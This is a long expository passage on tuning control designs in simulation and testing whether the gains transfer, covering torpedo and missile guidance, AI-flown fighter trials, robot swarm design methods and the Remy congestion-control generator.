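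The fourth stage uses two of the stronger checks on transfer, a different simulator and the real system. But retuning a design after it fails a check makes that check weaker. Once engineers have changed the design to fix a failure in the second simulator, that simulator has become part of the tuning, so a later pass there is weaker evidence of how the design will perform in other conditions.

Larham's complaint about the method is practical. It is expensive and needs many experienced people.

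### Automating the adjustment

In principle, a program could generate the whole design from the performance requirements, as long as it could measure how far each candidate fell short of them. Larham considers this impractical for the foreseeable future. He also expects that people could not understand the resulting design, and he rejects self-learning neural networks for the same reason. The design team, the customer and the operators all need to understand how the weapon behaves.

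He therefore proposes keeping the traditional structure and letting an optimiser set its free parameters, including those in the rules for when to use each tactic. The optimiser would tune the subsystems one after another, scoring each change in simulated engagements.

Working in sequence makes each search smaller, but it can miss improvements that need two changes at once. Suppose a decision maker can wait a short or a long time before it calls a search tactic, and the tactic can cover a narrow or a wide area. The success rates might be:

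| | Wide search | Narrow search |
|---|---|---|
| Long wait | 70% | 50% |
| Short wait | 65% | 85% |

If an optimiser starts with a long wait and a wide search, changing either setting alone makes the result worse, so it stays at 70 per cent however often it repeats the sequence. Engineers tuning by hand can get stuck in the same way, though they have a chance to notice the problem in their third stage.

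Larham estimates that each iteration of the optimiser might need as many as 100 repetitions of each of about 100 scenarios, or about 10,000 simulations, and each simulation might cover an entire engagement in detail. The simulations are largely independent, so many processors can share the work. Larham says clusters of ordinary PCs could already do this about 15 years earlier, and he suggests using idle computers on a company network.

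He offers these figures as an estimate of computing load, not as advice on how to divide the runs. New scenarios reduce selection bias more than repeats do, so an engineer with the same budget would get a more trustworthy score from 10,000 different engagements, if the simulator can generate that many.

### Two small demonstrations

Larham's first example comes from a 2003 paper by Kierstead and DelBalzo, who used a genetic algorithm, a kind of evolutionary algorithm, to plan a search for a moving target. The search area measured about 46 by 165 nautical miles, and the target was easier to detect in some parts than in others. The searcher had 40 hours and travelled at 15 knots. The target moved at 5 knots, changed course every three hours and turned back at the boundaries.

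The planned path had a 35 per cent chance of finding the target at some point during the search. A standard ladder search, which sweeps back and forth in parallel lines, had a 24 per cent chance, and an optimised ladder had 29. Tuning the ladder thus accounted for 5 of the 11 percentage points gained, and abandoning it for the other 6. Larham says a more modern method would probably do at least as well as the genetic algorithm.

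His second example is his own 2007 experiment, which tuned part of a torpedo's final approach. He scored settings on both the chance of losing contact and the accuracy of the final position, over a range of target speeds, turn rates and starting positions. He used random search because there were fairly few possible settings and the method is certain to find the best one eventually, if slowly. In the one case he plots, the algorithm tuned by random search did better than the hand-tuned one, whose success rate dropped sharply when the torpedo crossed the target's axis.

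Larham admits that a more competent designer would have foreseen and corrected the drop, but adds that the hand-tuned version was worse even without the drop. Still, comparison with a flawed design exaggerates what automatic tuning can add, and a single plotted case does not show the average gain over the whole range.

Larham reports no held-out test for either example. The search path might depend on the target changing course every three hours, and the homing algorithm might fail at speeds outside the tuned range. He is cautious about such demonstrations in general, because people can choose toy problems that make machine learning look good. He leaves open how an automatically tuned complete system would compare with a hand-tuned one, but guesses from the record of chess engines that the two would perform about equally well.

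### The exam question

Larham adds a caveat to his proposal that the weapon should "do something sensible" when it faces a target or environment the contract does not specify, because the designers' job is not just to "answer the exam question" of the acceptance simulations.

Automatic tuning makes it harder to judge a system by its contract scenarios. An experienced engineer may reject a setting that passes every scenario because it would make the system behave absurdly against a slightly different target. Unless the score penalises such behaviour, an optimiser will select a setting that does slightly better in the contract scenarios, however much performance it loses outside them. If the acceptance simulations use the same scenarios as the tuning, a pass only repeats the tuning result, and the customer learns almost nothing new from it.

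Keeping the hand-designed structure offers some protection because a reviewer can read the decision maker's rules and ask what happens when none of them applies, which is much harder with a neural network. But reviewers can check only the situations they think of, and a readable rule can still contain a badly chosen threshold.

Larham's partial remedy is to optimise the target's tactics as well, as game-playing programs do when they train against themselves. If $J(\theta, \phi)$ is the weapon's average score with parameters $\theta$ against a target using tactics $\phi$, ordinary tuning looks for the $\theta$ that maximises $J(\theta, \phi_0)$, where $\phi_0$ is the behaviour in the contract. One version of Larham's idea would instead look for

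$$\max_\theta \; \min_{\phi \in \Phi} \; J(\theta, \phi),$$

the design with the best result against its most damaging opponent in a set $\Phi$. A weakness that $\phi_0$ never exposes then lowers the score as soon as the search finds a target that exploits it.

The remedy is partial because someone has to define $\Phi$, and any tactic left out of it has no effect on the result. It also doesn't address unfamiliar sonar conditions or target signatures unless the search can vary those too. If the simulator has faults, the simulated target can exploit them just as the weapon can, and the weapon may then be designed to counter behavior that is impossible in reality. Larham doesn't describe any experiment with the idea.

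### Many gains, one engagement

Nine years earlier, Reardon, Lloyd and Perel (2010) described automatic tuning at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in *Tuning Missile Guidance and Control Algorithms Using Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation*. They too kept a hand-designed algorithm and changed only its parameters, but they changed all the parameters together so the search could account for interactions between them.

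Their optimiser estimates which way to move each parameter from only two measurements of the cost $y$, the quantity it tries to reduce. It adds a small random step to every parameter, measures the cost, reverses all the steps and measures again. For parameter $i$, the estimated slope is

$$\hat g_i = \frac{y(\theta + c\Delta) - y(\theta - c\Delta)}{2c\,\Delta_i},$$

where $c$ sets the size of the steps and each $\Delta_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. Any single estimate mixes in the effects of the other parameters, but their signs are random, so those effects tend to cancel over many rounds. The optimiser then moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the cost. Changing the parameters one at a time would take two measurements for each of them.

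Reardon and colleagues say a tuned design should work in a large variety of engagements, and they suggest averaging the objective function over a group of them, either fixed or drawn at random from a pool in each round. The best values also vary with flight conditions, as they did for the drones flown at different speeds. Their solution is to tune separate values for several conditions and have the missile interpolate between them in flight.

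They also describe a flaw that an optimiser could exploit. Missile simulations do not usually stop when acceleration exceeds what the airframe can withstand, so a flight that would have torn the missile apart can count as a success. Scoring those flights as zero fixes this but makes the score change abruptly at the limit, so its slope is hard to estimate. They suggest reducing the score smoothly as acceleration approaches the limit.

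The worked example is much narrower than the advice, covering one engagement in one altitude band against one target flying one kind of evasive manoeuvre. Each cost measurement averaged 25 simulated flights, and each round used six measurements to steady the estimate, so 100 rounds took 15,000 flights. This total is only one and a half times Larham's estimate for a single iteration, largely because the example used one scenario instead of a hundred.

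Tuning reduced the cost by about 20 per cent. As a final check, Reardon and colleagues ran the original and tuned designs 100 times each in the same engagement. The average miss distance was 10 per cent smaller after tuning, so the gain was probably not due to noise in the 25-flight averages. This check cannot show whether the gain would hold for a different manoeuvre, and they report no test against another target.

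### A software pilot with one opponent

Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Adaptive Training of Agent-based Sparring Partners for Fighter Pilots*, wanted simulated opponents that could adapt to the pilots training against them. They developed the method further in *Adaptive Simulation-based Training of AI Decision-makers using Bayesian Optimization* (2017). Their software pilot followed hand-designed rules with ten adjustable settings, such as how close an enemy must come before the pilot pursues it. Only two settings, the speed of approach and the delay before firing, had much effect in the chosen scenario, so the researchers tuned those and left the rest at their defaults.

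The results were extremely noisy. An engagement lasted up to 300 seconds, and lower scores were better. If the tuned pilot survived, its score was the time $T$ at which the engagement ended, and if it lost, its score was $600 - T$. A win after 100 seconds scored 100, and a loss after 100 seconds scored 500. A gust of wind or a sensor error could change the score by hundreds of points even when the settings stayed the same.

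Bayesian optimisation normally tests one new candidate per round, and with so much noise its statistical model was often misleading. The researchers instead tried several candidates per round and ran each several times. They compared the resulting settings with the best ones from a grid search of 10,000 simulations. Over ten repetitions of the experiment, this method's settings were more consistent and closer to the grid search's best than those found by testing single candidates.

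According to the 2016 paper's abstract, the improved model also helps the software pilot predict its performance in "unexplored scenarios". The model's only inputs were the pilot's own settings, so it could estimate how an untested approach speed would perform against the same opponent in the same scenario, but it did not represent a different opponent. The 2017 abstract refers to unexplored areas of the parameter space, which is more precise because "scenarios" suggests transfer to new situations.

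The researchers tested against only one opponent, another software pilot with fixed settings. They suggested including weather, terrain and the opponent's settings in later work. A model with those inputs could predict results in new conditions, provided the optimiser could not set the conditions itself, because it would then select good weather and a weak opponent.

Israelsen and colleagues instead handled a changing opponent by tuning again, which is why they cared so much about using few simulations. Retuning suits a training simulator, where the software can change between sessions, better than a weapon that meets an unfamiliar target only once.

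| Design | What the optimiser set | Opponent during tuning | Other opponents tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area search, described by Larham | The search path | A target with one pattern of movement | None reported |
| Final approach, by Larham | Part of one homing algorithm | Targets with a range of speeds, turn rates and starting positions | None reported |
| Missile guidance, by Reardon and colleagues | Gains for one altitude band | One target with one kind of manoeuvre | None reported |
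| Software pilot, by Israelsen and colleagues | Two of ten settings | One software pilot with fixed settings | None |

### From the simulator to the air

Several air forces and companies have since flown fighter aircraft controlled by AI agents trained in simulation. These trials are relevant to the reality gap, but they provide little evidence about the value of keeping a hand-designed structure, because the agents are not hand-designed rules with a few tuned constants.

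DARPA (2023), the American military's research agency, reported on flights in December 2022 by the X-62A, a modified F-16. The team varied the starting conditions and the simulated opponents. It had no major problems but found "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which the programme manager said was to be expected. Because the opponents existed only in software, the flights could reveal errors in the simulated aircraft but not in the simulated enemy.

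The developers used such differences to improve the agents. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the team could update an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours. In later trials the X-62A flew against F-16s with human pilots, and Edwards Air Force Base reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Software can change for many reasons, so that total doesn't measure how wrong the simulator was. After so many changes, a successful late flight is evidence that the whole cycle of simulation, flight and correction works. Only an agent's first flight, before anyone adjusts it, tests transfer from the simulator alone.

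Choosing which agents to fly also introduces selection bias. Engineers on a 2026 missile-evasion project developed agents in randomised simulations and flew only the top performers, according to SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'*. To measure the reality gap separately from this bias, the engineers would need to score the chosen agents again on new simulated scenarios and compare those scores with the flight results.

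Other trials replaced more of the simulation with real equipment. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that the X-62A made 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a real aircraft in eight flights. The agent used live data from an infrared sensor, whereas earlier tests had used simulated target data. El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI* dates the flights to April 2026.

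Lockheed Martin gives neither the number of attempts nor a success rate in simulation for comparison. Even if there were only 27 attempts, all independent and successful, the true success rate under those conditions could be as low as about 90 per cent, because a run of 27 successes would still happen about one time in twenty at that rate ($0.895^{27} \approx 0.05$).

The Swedish manufacturer Saab has flown AI agents on its Gripen E fighter in combat scenarios beyond visual range. In 2025, FlightGlobal's *Saab hails AI agent trial as BVR game-changer for Gripen E* reported the company's claim that this was a world first. Those trials used an agent from another company, Helsing, and began with three flights, according to *Saab протестувала власні ШІ-агенти в керуванні винищувачем Gripen E* from the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна. In November 2026, Saab announced flights with its own agents,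 which had trained for millions of simulated hours. Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* (2026) calls the capability "validated under real flight conditions" but includes no scores from the simulator or the aircraft.

Without scores, a reader cannot tell whether "validated" means that the agent controlled the aircraft safely, made sensible decisions, or won as often as in simulation. Saab plans to fly the agents in a wider range of scenarios. Dagens PS's *Därför satsar Saab på AI i Gripen* quotes Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, as saying that the harder question is how to turn successful flights into a reliable capability. When DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had flown a modified standard F-16, the programme's manager was similarly cautious, saying that many hard questions remained about how well combat AI would perform, and how far people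 could trust it, in the confusion of real warfare.

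## Robot swarms: tuned hand-written modules against evolved neural networks

Unlike the fighter trials, studies of robot swarms include scores for the same software in the simulator and on real robots. A swarm is a large group of simple robots that work together without a leader. Each robot reacts only to what it senses nearby, so it is hard to work out what each one must do for the whole group to, for example, gather in one place. Designers usually find out by trial and error in simulation, but an optimiser can do that search instead.

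Mauro Birattari's laboratory in Brussels has compared two forms of this automatic design on real robots. In one, the optimiser shapes a neural network freely, while in the other it can only combine and tune behaviours that people have written. The comparison tests whether keeping part of a design hand-made helps its gains transfer.

### Two ways to generate the software

The laboratory's usual robot is the e-puck, which has two wheels and is about 7 cm across. It senses obstacles, light, the colour of the floor (black, grey or white) and the number and direction of other robots within about 70 cm. Its software reads the sensors and sets each wheel's speed ten times a second.

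In *neuro-evolution*, a neural network turns the sensor readings directly into wheel speeds. An evolutionary algorithm sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each reading affects each wheel. EvoStick, the simplest version, has 25 inputs and two outputs, so it has 50 weights. It starts with 100 random networks and tests each in ten simulated runs. It then keeps the best 20 unchanged and makes 80 new networks by adding random numbers to the weights of those 20. A budget of 200,000 runs allows about 200 rounds.

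Birattari's group developed the alternative, a family of methods named AutoMoDe (automatic modular design). People write a set of small behaviours and conditions once, and an optimiser assembles them into a *probabilistic finite-state machine*, a program that is always in one of a few states, each with its own behaviour, and may switch states when a condition holds. The Chocolate version has six behaviours: explore, stop, approach light, avoid light, approach other robots and avoid other robots. The conditions for switching are black, grey or white floor, many or few neighbours, and chance. A machine can have up to four states, each with up to four transitions to other states.

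Suppose the robots must carry imaginary items from black patches to a white nest with a lamp behind it. A machine for this job could explore until the floor turns black, approach the light until the floor turns white, and then explore again. The optimiser also sets design parameters inside the modules. For example, the condition "many neighbours" comes true with probability

$$z(n) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\eta(\xi - n)}},$$

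where $n$ is the number of robots nearby. The parameter $\xi$ is the number at which the chance reaches one half, and $\eta$ sets how sharply it rises.

Chocolate resembles Larham's torpedo design, which has tactics and a decision maker, but Chocolate's optimiser chooses the modules and the links between them as well as the parameters. The optimiser tests many candidates on the same series of starting positions, drops any that perform significantly worse than another, and generates new candidates similar to the survivors.

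### Five missions on real robots

*Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) compared Chocolate with nine versions of neuro-evolution. One was EvoStick. Four used CMA-ES or xNES, optimisers that keep a statistical description of promising weights and draw new candidates from it. Four used NEAT, which also changes the connections in the network. Each method designed software for 20 e-pucks on five missions, in a walled arena of about 5 square metres.

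| Mission | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Gather on either one of two black areas | Total time robots spend on the more crowded area |
| Homing | Gather on a single black area | Robots there at the end |
| Foraging | Travel between black food sources and a white nest | Round trips |
| Shelter | Gather in a white area with walls on three sides | Total time robots spend inside |
| Directional gate | Pass through a gate from north to south | Correct passages minus wrong ones |

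Every method used the same simulator and had 200,000 simulated runs for each design. Hasselmann and colleagues ran each method ten times on each mission, producing 500 designs. They did not adjust any method to suit a mission, and they loaded the finished software onto the robots unchanged. All the methods varied the simulated scenarios in two standard ways, with random noise in the sensors and wheels and with random starting positions, so a lack of these cannot explain why some transferred worse than others.

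In simulation, the neural networks generally did about as well as Chocolate and sometimes better. On the real robots, every neuro-evolutionary method lost much of its score, did significantly worse than Chocolate, and scored only marginally better than robots that wandered at random. The nine methods' small differences in simulation disappeared, so the simulated ranking would not have helped in choosing among them. The advanced optimisers showed no relevant advantage over EvoStick in either setting.

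Chocolate also lost performance, but less than EvoStick. In a later experiment, reported in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, Ligot and Birattari (2022) used the same two methods to make new designs for aggregation and foraging. On real robots, Chocolate's designs scored on average 29 per cent lower than in simulation, and EvoStick's scored 81 per cent lower.

Selection bias explains little of this, because the networks still did well when Hasselmann and colleagues ran the finished designs again in simulation. The trouble appeared only with real robots, which clustered together, mostly against the walls, more than the simulated ones did. Hasselmann and colleagues put this down to friction, since simulated robots slipped past each other and along the walls, while real ones got stuck. The real robots also differed slightly from one another in their sensors and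 motors, while the simulated ones were identical.

Ligot, Kuckling and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic modular design of robot swarms using behavior trees*, described how this can ruin a strategy. The evolved robots foraged by driving in circles that passed through a food source and the nest, which worked well in simulation. The real robots drove much smaller circles and ended up crowded near the lamp. Robots with the modular designs mostly explored at random until they found food, then headed for the lamp. Steering by the lamp lets a robot correct for a slightly weak wheel, which could make a robot that relies on a circle of the right size miss the food altogether.

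### What the random walk shows

Hasselmann and colleagues also tested a hand-written program that nobody had tuned. A robot running it drives straight until it meets an obstacle, turns on the spot for a random time, and drives on. Its score was low but nearly the same in simulation and reality.

If the simulator had been badly wrong about how the robots move, the random walk's score should have changed too. Hasselmann and colleagues conclude that the simulator was reasonably faithful, and that most of the networks' drop in performance came from optimisation, which had fitted them to details of the simulator that don't hold in reality. The simulator's errors were the same for every method, but some methods depended on them more than others.

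The random walk is a useful but limited control. Its low score has little room to fall, although that alone would not explain why the robots' paths also looked almost the same in simulation and reality. The random walk also uses only the wheels and the obstacle sensors, so it cannot reveal errors in the simulated light sensors or in how the simulated robots detect each other. Chocolate's results help fill this gap because its designs use those sensors and still worked satisfactorily.

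A harder problem is that the random walk differs from the evolved networks in two ways: nobody optimised it, and a person wrote its rule for turning away from obstacles. That rule may be what kept the robots from getting stuck. Testing networks with random weights, or from an early round of evolution, would have shown which difference mattered. Hasselmann and colleagues mention earlier results in which stopping evolution early showed promise for improving transfer, but say the approach needs more research.

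The friction error can do harm even if the optimiser did not favour designs that exploit it. If bumping into a wall doesn't lower the score in simulation, designs that bump into walls survive alongside those that don't. The experiment does not show whether evolution favoured such designs or merely failed to remove them.

### Does restricting the design protect it?

Hasselmann and colleagues explain Chocolate's advantage by the *bias-variance trade-off*, an idea from statistics. When a program fits a model to data, its expected squared error on new cases is

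$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}.$$

Bias is error from a model being too simple to represent the truth, and variance is error from the fitted model changing with accidental details of the data. A flexible model has little bias but high variance. Chocolate is deliberately limited to fixed modules, which adds bias because they rule out many possible behaviours, but should make its designs depend less on accidental details of the simulator.

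This is more an analogy than a derivation. More data reduces variance, but extra runs in a simulator would not correct a wrong friction value.

The behaviours a design space contains seem to matter more than the number of designs in it. Chocolate's modules react to floor colour, light and neighbours, and all the moving ones avoid obstacles, so most ways of combining them give a robot that can cope with small errors in its motion. The number of possible designs doesn't explain the result, although the limit on selection bias favours small design spaces. If each weight can take ten values, EvoStick has $10^{50}$ possible networks, and a similar rough count of Chocolate's largest machines, including thresholds and probabilities, comes within a few powers of ten of that. Some of the CMA-ES and xNES networks had an extra layer and about 350 weights, seven times as many as EvoStick, yet they performed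 much the same on the robots.

Ligot and colleagues tested whether the finite-state machine was responsible. They gave the same twelve modules to a method called Maple, which arranges them in a *behaviour tree*, a structure from video games that checks conditions in a fixed order. In simulation, EvoStick matched Maple and Chocolate on foraging and beat both on aggregation. On real robots, it did significantly worse than both on each mission. Changing the structure around the modules made little difference, which suggests that the modules protected against the performance drop on real robots.

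Maple's trees allow only one condition to end each behaviour, so Maple has far fewer possible designs than Chocolate. In their study, Maple found better designs than Chocolate on both missions with 5,000 simulated runs. With 200,000 runs, Chocolate did better on foraging because its robots learned to stay out of the nest while searching for food, a strategy that Maple apparently could not express. These comparisons, made only in simulation, show that tightly restricting the possible designs helps a short search but can prevent a longer one from finding the best designs.

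The 2021 comparison calls for caution, partly because it comes from the Brussels group that invented AutoMoDe. So do the other swarm studies described here, so a replication by another laboratory would add more than another study from the same group. The missions also suit the modules. Foraging, for example, requires a robot to recognise black and white floor and head for a light, and Chocolate has a module for each. All the missions but the directional gate, four of the five, closely resemble ones from the group's earlier AutoMoDe studies. The networks might do better on a task that requires a movement outside the six behaviours.

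The equal budget of simulated runs also doesn't count the human work of writing the modules. People who knew the e-puck wrote them, so Chocolate had built-in knowledge that the networks had to evolve from scratch. This is not a flaw if the question is which method an engineer should use. But the benefit may come from the quality of the modules rather than from restricting the optimiser, since badly written modules would restrict it just as much.

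The rule against adjusting a method to a mission also matters. Birattari, Ligot and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms*, justify it with an imaginary gardener who takes her swarm to three or four customers a day. Her computers design the software for each garden while she drives there, so nobody has time to inspect or correct it. They say that letting people tailor the design would make more sense for a single mission. Researchers using neural networks often tailor their designs by changing the score or the inputs until the behaviour looks right. The 2021 result shows that networks transferred badly without such help, but not how well they would transfer with it.

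Varying the simulated conditions more widely might also have helped. The simulator added noise, but its robots were identical and its friction was inaccurate. One option is to vary the friction from one simulated world to the next, as Muratore and colleagues did, but Hasselmann and colleagues did not test this on the swarm. They warn that correcting the simulator after watching particular designs fail may help only those designs. *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics*, a review of the field, adds that highly accurate simulation of thousands of robots would take more computing power than is reasonably available.

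### Human designers with and without the modules

An earlier experiment, reported in *AutoMoDe-Chocolate* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2015), tested the effect of restricting human designers to the AutoMoDe modules. Five doctoral students with about two years' experience of swarm robotics took part. Each invented one task without knowing which design methods the study would compare, then programmed two of the other students' tasks, one freely and one using only the modules. They had four hours per task and could test in the simulator but not on robots. The study also used EvoStick and Vanilla (an earlier AutoMoDe method with a weaker optimiser than Chocolate's) to generate software for the same five tasks.

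On the real robots, the students did best when they had to use the modules. Vanilla came next, and both did significantly better than EvoStick and the students' unrestricted programs. This surprised the students, who had expected to do better without the restriction. Their unrestricted programs also appeared to transfer less well than their modular ones, which suggests that poor transfer is not limited to neural networks. A person who keeps adjusting a program until it works in the simulator is also optimising it for that simulator.

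Time may explain part of the difference, since four hours is not long to write and debug a swarm program from scratch, while the modules already worked. The sample was also small. Each method produced only one design per task, so running each design ten times could not average out chance differences in what a student happened to write.

Vanilla used the same modules as the restricted students but did worse, so Francesca and colleagues suspected that its optimiser was at fault. They replaced it with a better one, named the result Chocolate, and repeated the robot tests. Chocolate did significantly better than both Vanilla and the restricted students. They infer that it would also beat the unrestricted students, whom they did not test again. A better optimiser therefore improved performance on real robots with modular designs, whereas CMA-ES, xNES and NEAT brought no such gain with neural networks.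 However, those optimisers brought no relevant gain in simulation either, which limits the comparison.

The modules did not always protect a design from the gap between simulation and reality. In one task, the robots had to spread out into the largest possible connected network, in an empty arena with no lamp or coloured floor. EvoStick did better than Vanilla, and in the repeat tests all three modular methods showed a noticeable gap. Francesca and colleagues suggest that the task depends on measuring the distance to other robots, which the e-puck does imprecisely. If so, restricting the design to modules would help little, because every good solution would rely on the part of the simulator that is wrong.

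### A second simulator as a warning

Tests with 20 robots are slow and expensive. Ligot and Birattari studied whether a deliberately altered simulator, which they call a *pseudo-reality*, could replace them in predicting performance losses on real robots. The idea is that a design that fails when the simulator changes slightly will probably also fail on real robots, even if the change doesn't make the simulator more realistic.

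The main altered simulator differs from the original only in its noise. The wheels have three times as much noise, the light sensors have eighteen times as much, and robots fail to locate a neighbour 90 per cent of the time instead of 85. Another version draws its noise levels at random from set ranges for each test.

Ligot and Birattari collected 1,021 designs from seven earlier studies, all with known scores on real e-pucks, and ran them in each simulator. They measured the error of a prediction as

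$$\text{error} = \left(\frac{\text{predicted score} - \text{real score}}{\text{real score}}\right)^2.$$

The table gives the median error for each kind of design. The human group includes the random walk.

| Designs | Original simulator | Altered simulator | Random noise levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved neural networks | Almost 26 | 1 | 1.58 |
| Optimised modules | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Human-written | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

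An error of 26 means the simulator predicted about six times the real score, and an error of 0.1 means the prediction was off by about a third. The altered simulator overestimated the neural networks' scores far less, but its error of 1 still means that a typical prediction was off by as much as the real score itself. For the other designs, the choice of simulator made hardly any difference.

The altered simulator was also better at predicting which of two designs of different kinds would do better on real robots. It was correct 67 per cent of the time, against 51 per cent for the original. For two designs of the same kind, both simulators' predictions were correct less than half the time. An engineer could use such a test to reject a fragile type of design, but not to choose the best of several similar ones. Averaging over more simulators would not solve this. With random noise levels, the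 accuracy of comparisons stopped improving at about 30 simulators and was lower with 500.

To test whether the altered simulator predicted better because it was closer to reality, Ligot and Birattari used it to design new software. Chocolate's designs lost 25 per cent of their simulated score on real robots, against 29 per cent with the original simulator, and EvoStick's lost 86 per cent, against 81 per cent. Both differences are within the measurement uncertainty. The networks came to depend on whichever simulator evolution used, which is the strongest evidence in these studies that the loss does not come from one unusually bad simulator.

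The researchers had found the altered simulator by trial and error, looking for noise levels that would reproduce an earlier result in which EvoStick won in simulation and lost on real robots. Because they chose a simulator that makes evolved networks fail, it will naturally predict that failure, which gives it an advantage in the test. The later test covered many more methods and missions, which makes the result more convincing, but nearly all of it involved the same type of robot and the same two broad approaches.

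Some researchers now test designs in pseudo-reality, a second simulator that differs from the original, instead of on real robots. *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms*, for instance, scores each design ten times in the original simulator and ten times in one with different noise. A design that passes could still fail on real robots because of friction, which both simulators model in the same way.

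### Moving the software to another robot

Switching robots is another way to test whether a design depends on details of its simulator. In *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms*, Kegeleirs, Garzón Ramos and colleagues (2023) used the e-puck and the Mercator, a robot about three times as large with equivalent sensors. They scaled the arena to match and used Chocolate and EvoStick to design software for each robot on three missions, producing 120 designs. They then swapped the software between the robots.

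In simulation, EvoStick's designs did better than Chocolate's on the robot they were made for, but worse after the swap to a new robot. The reversal occurred without real robots, so the reality gap cannot explain it. On physical robots, both methods' designs performed worse after the swap, but Chocolate's transferred better. Running the design method again for the new robot gave the best results, much as the racing drone needed new tuning for each track.

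Unexpectedly, EvoStick's software did better on real Mercators than on real e-pucks, although its developers had made it for the e-puck. The size of the loss therefore depends on the robot as well as the method, and results from the e-puck alone may make neural networks look worse than they would on other robots. Kegeleirs and colleagues call their study preliminary. It used only three robots of each kind, so the robots interacted far less than they would in a swarm of twenty.

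The group has since moved to environments that react to the swarm. In *Automatically designing robot swarms in environments populated by other robots*, Garzón Ramos and Birattari (2024) designed software for five "shepherd" robots that had to gather, scatter or herd ten "sheep". Both a modular method and an evolved neural network did better than human designers and a random walk. The experiments were run only in simulation, so they do not show whether either method would keep its advantage on real robots. The sheep also followed fixed rules that did not adapt to the shepherds' tactics.

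## Internet congestion control: rules tuned for one set of networks and tested on others

Like robots in a swarm, computers sharing a network each act only on their own measurements, and the result depends on what all the others do. When two people in a house upload videos over the same 10 Mbps connection, their computers, not the network, usually determine how the capacity is divided. If both send too fast, data queues at the slowest link, the *bottleneck*, and delays a video call on the same connection. Once the queue fills the memory set aside for it, the *buffer*, the equipment discards data and the computers have to send it again.

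*Congestion control* is the software in each computer that decides when to send data. It is usually part of TCP, the Transmission Control Protocol, which carries most web traffic. Engineers have written many versions by hand since the 1980s, including Cubic, the default on Linux. No designer can list every network a version will run on, so congestion control is a good subject for measuring whether gains from tuning transfer to untested conditions.

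### How Remy builds a rule table

*TCP ex Machina* (Winstein and Balakrishnan, 2013) introduced Remy, a program that designs congestion-control rules in simulation. An engineer describes the expected range of networks, their traffic and the goal. Remy then produces a table of rules, which stays fixed once computers start using it.

A computer sends data in packets, and the receiver returns a short acknowledgement of each. The *round-trip time* is the time between sending a packet and getting its acknowledgement. In the 2014 version of Remy, the sender updates four signals after every acknowledgement. The descriptions on the right follow a talk by Winstein (2014).

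| Signal | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Average time between recent acknowledgements | How fast packets are arriving now |
| The same average over a longer period | How fast they have been arriving |
| Average time between the sending of the acknowledged packets | How fast the computer was sending |
| Latest round-trip time divided by the shortest so far | How long the queue is |

The sender looks up these values in the table and finds three numbers, $m$, $b$ and $\tau$. The first two change the *window*, the number of packets that may be on their way without an acknowledgement:

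$$\text{new window} = m \times \text{window} + b.$$

The third, $\tau$, is the shortest time allowed between packets. In an example from Winstein's talk, the best single rule for all situations was $m = 0.9$, $b = 4$ and $\tau = 3.3$ milliseconds. Repeating that rule brings the window to $4/(1-0.9) = 40$ packets, whatever its starting size. A table with many rules can move the window toward a large size when the queue is short and a small size when it is long.

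Remy scores each sender by

$$\log(\text{throughput}) - \delta \log(\text{delay}),$$

where throughput is the rate at which data arrives and $\delta$ sets the importance of delay. With $\delta = 1$, doubling the throughput is worth as much as halving the delay. The logarithm also encourages sharing, because halving one sender's throughput pays off only if another's more than doubles. Remy adds up the scores of all the senders and averages the total over the simulated networks.

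Remy starts with a single rule that covers every situation. It draws at least 16 networks from the range the engineer specified, tries about 100 changes to the rule on those networks, keeps the best one, and repeats until no change improves the results. It then splits the rule into several, dividing each signal's range at its median, and improves the new rules one by one, starting with the most used. Later it splits the most used rule again. The 2013 rule tables for general use had between 162 and 204 rules.

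Remy can change more than an optimiser that sets twelve gains in a drone controller, because it also determines how many rules there are and where to divide them, but people chose the signals and the kinds of action. Remy draws new networks each time it works on a rule and revisits old rules in later rounds, so it can replace an action that scored best by luck on one set of 16 networks.

### Widening one condition at a time

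In *An Experimental Study of the Learnability of Congestion Control* (2014), Sivaraman, Winstein and colleagues used Remy to measure which mistakes in the engineer's description matter most. They tuned tables on narrow and wide ranges of one condition, then tested them in ns-2, a separate simulator.

| Condition | What the tables were tuned on | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Link speed | 22–44, 10–100, 3.2–320 or 1–1,000 Mbps | 1–1,000 Mbps |
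| Number of senders | Up to 2, 10, 20, 50 or 100 | 1–100 |
| Shortest round-trip time | Exactly 150, 145–155, 140–160 or 50–250 ms | 1–300 ms |
| Layout | One bottleneck or two | Two bottlenecks |
| Competing traffic | Other Remy senders, with or without TCP | Both situations |

The researchers first checked Remy's search by tuning a table for one exact network and testing it on that same network. The table came within 5 per cent of the throughput and 10 per cent of the delay of a hypothetical ideal scheme that knows the whole network and exactly when each computer will send. This makes a weak search a less likely explanation for failures elsewhere, though it doesn't prove that Remy finds the best table for harder problems.

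*Link speed* could be given the widest range with little loss of performance. On links of 22 to 44 Mbps, the table tuned for a thousand-fold range of speeds came within 3 per cent of the throughput of a table tuned only for those links, but its queueing delay was 46 per cent higher. The effect on the score was modest, partly because the score is based on total delay, which includes the 150 ms that a packet's round trip takes even without a queue. The wide-range table matched or beat Cubic at every speed from 1 to 1,000 Mbps.

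The narrow tables did slightly better within their own ranges but deteriorated outside them, as Winstein and Balakrishnan had found the year before with a table tuned for exactly 15 Mbps. The wide table's success shows that one set of rules can cover a very large known range. Whether those rules work beyond that range is unknown, since nobody tested the table below 1 Mbps or above 1,000 Mbps.

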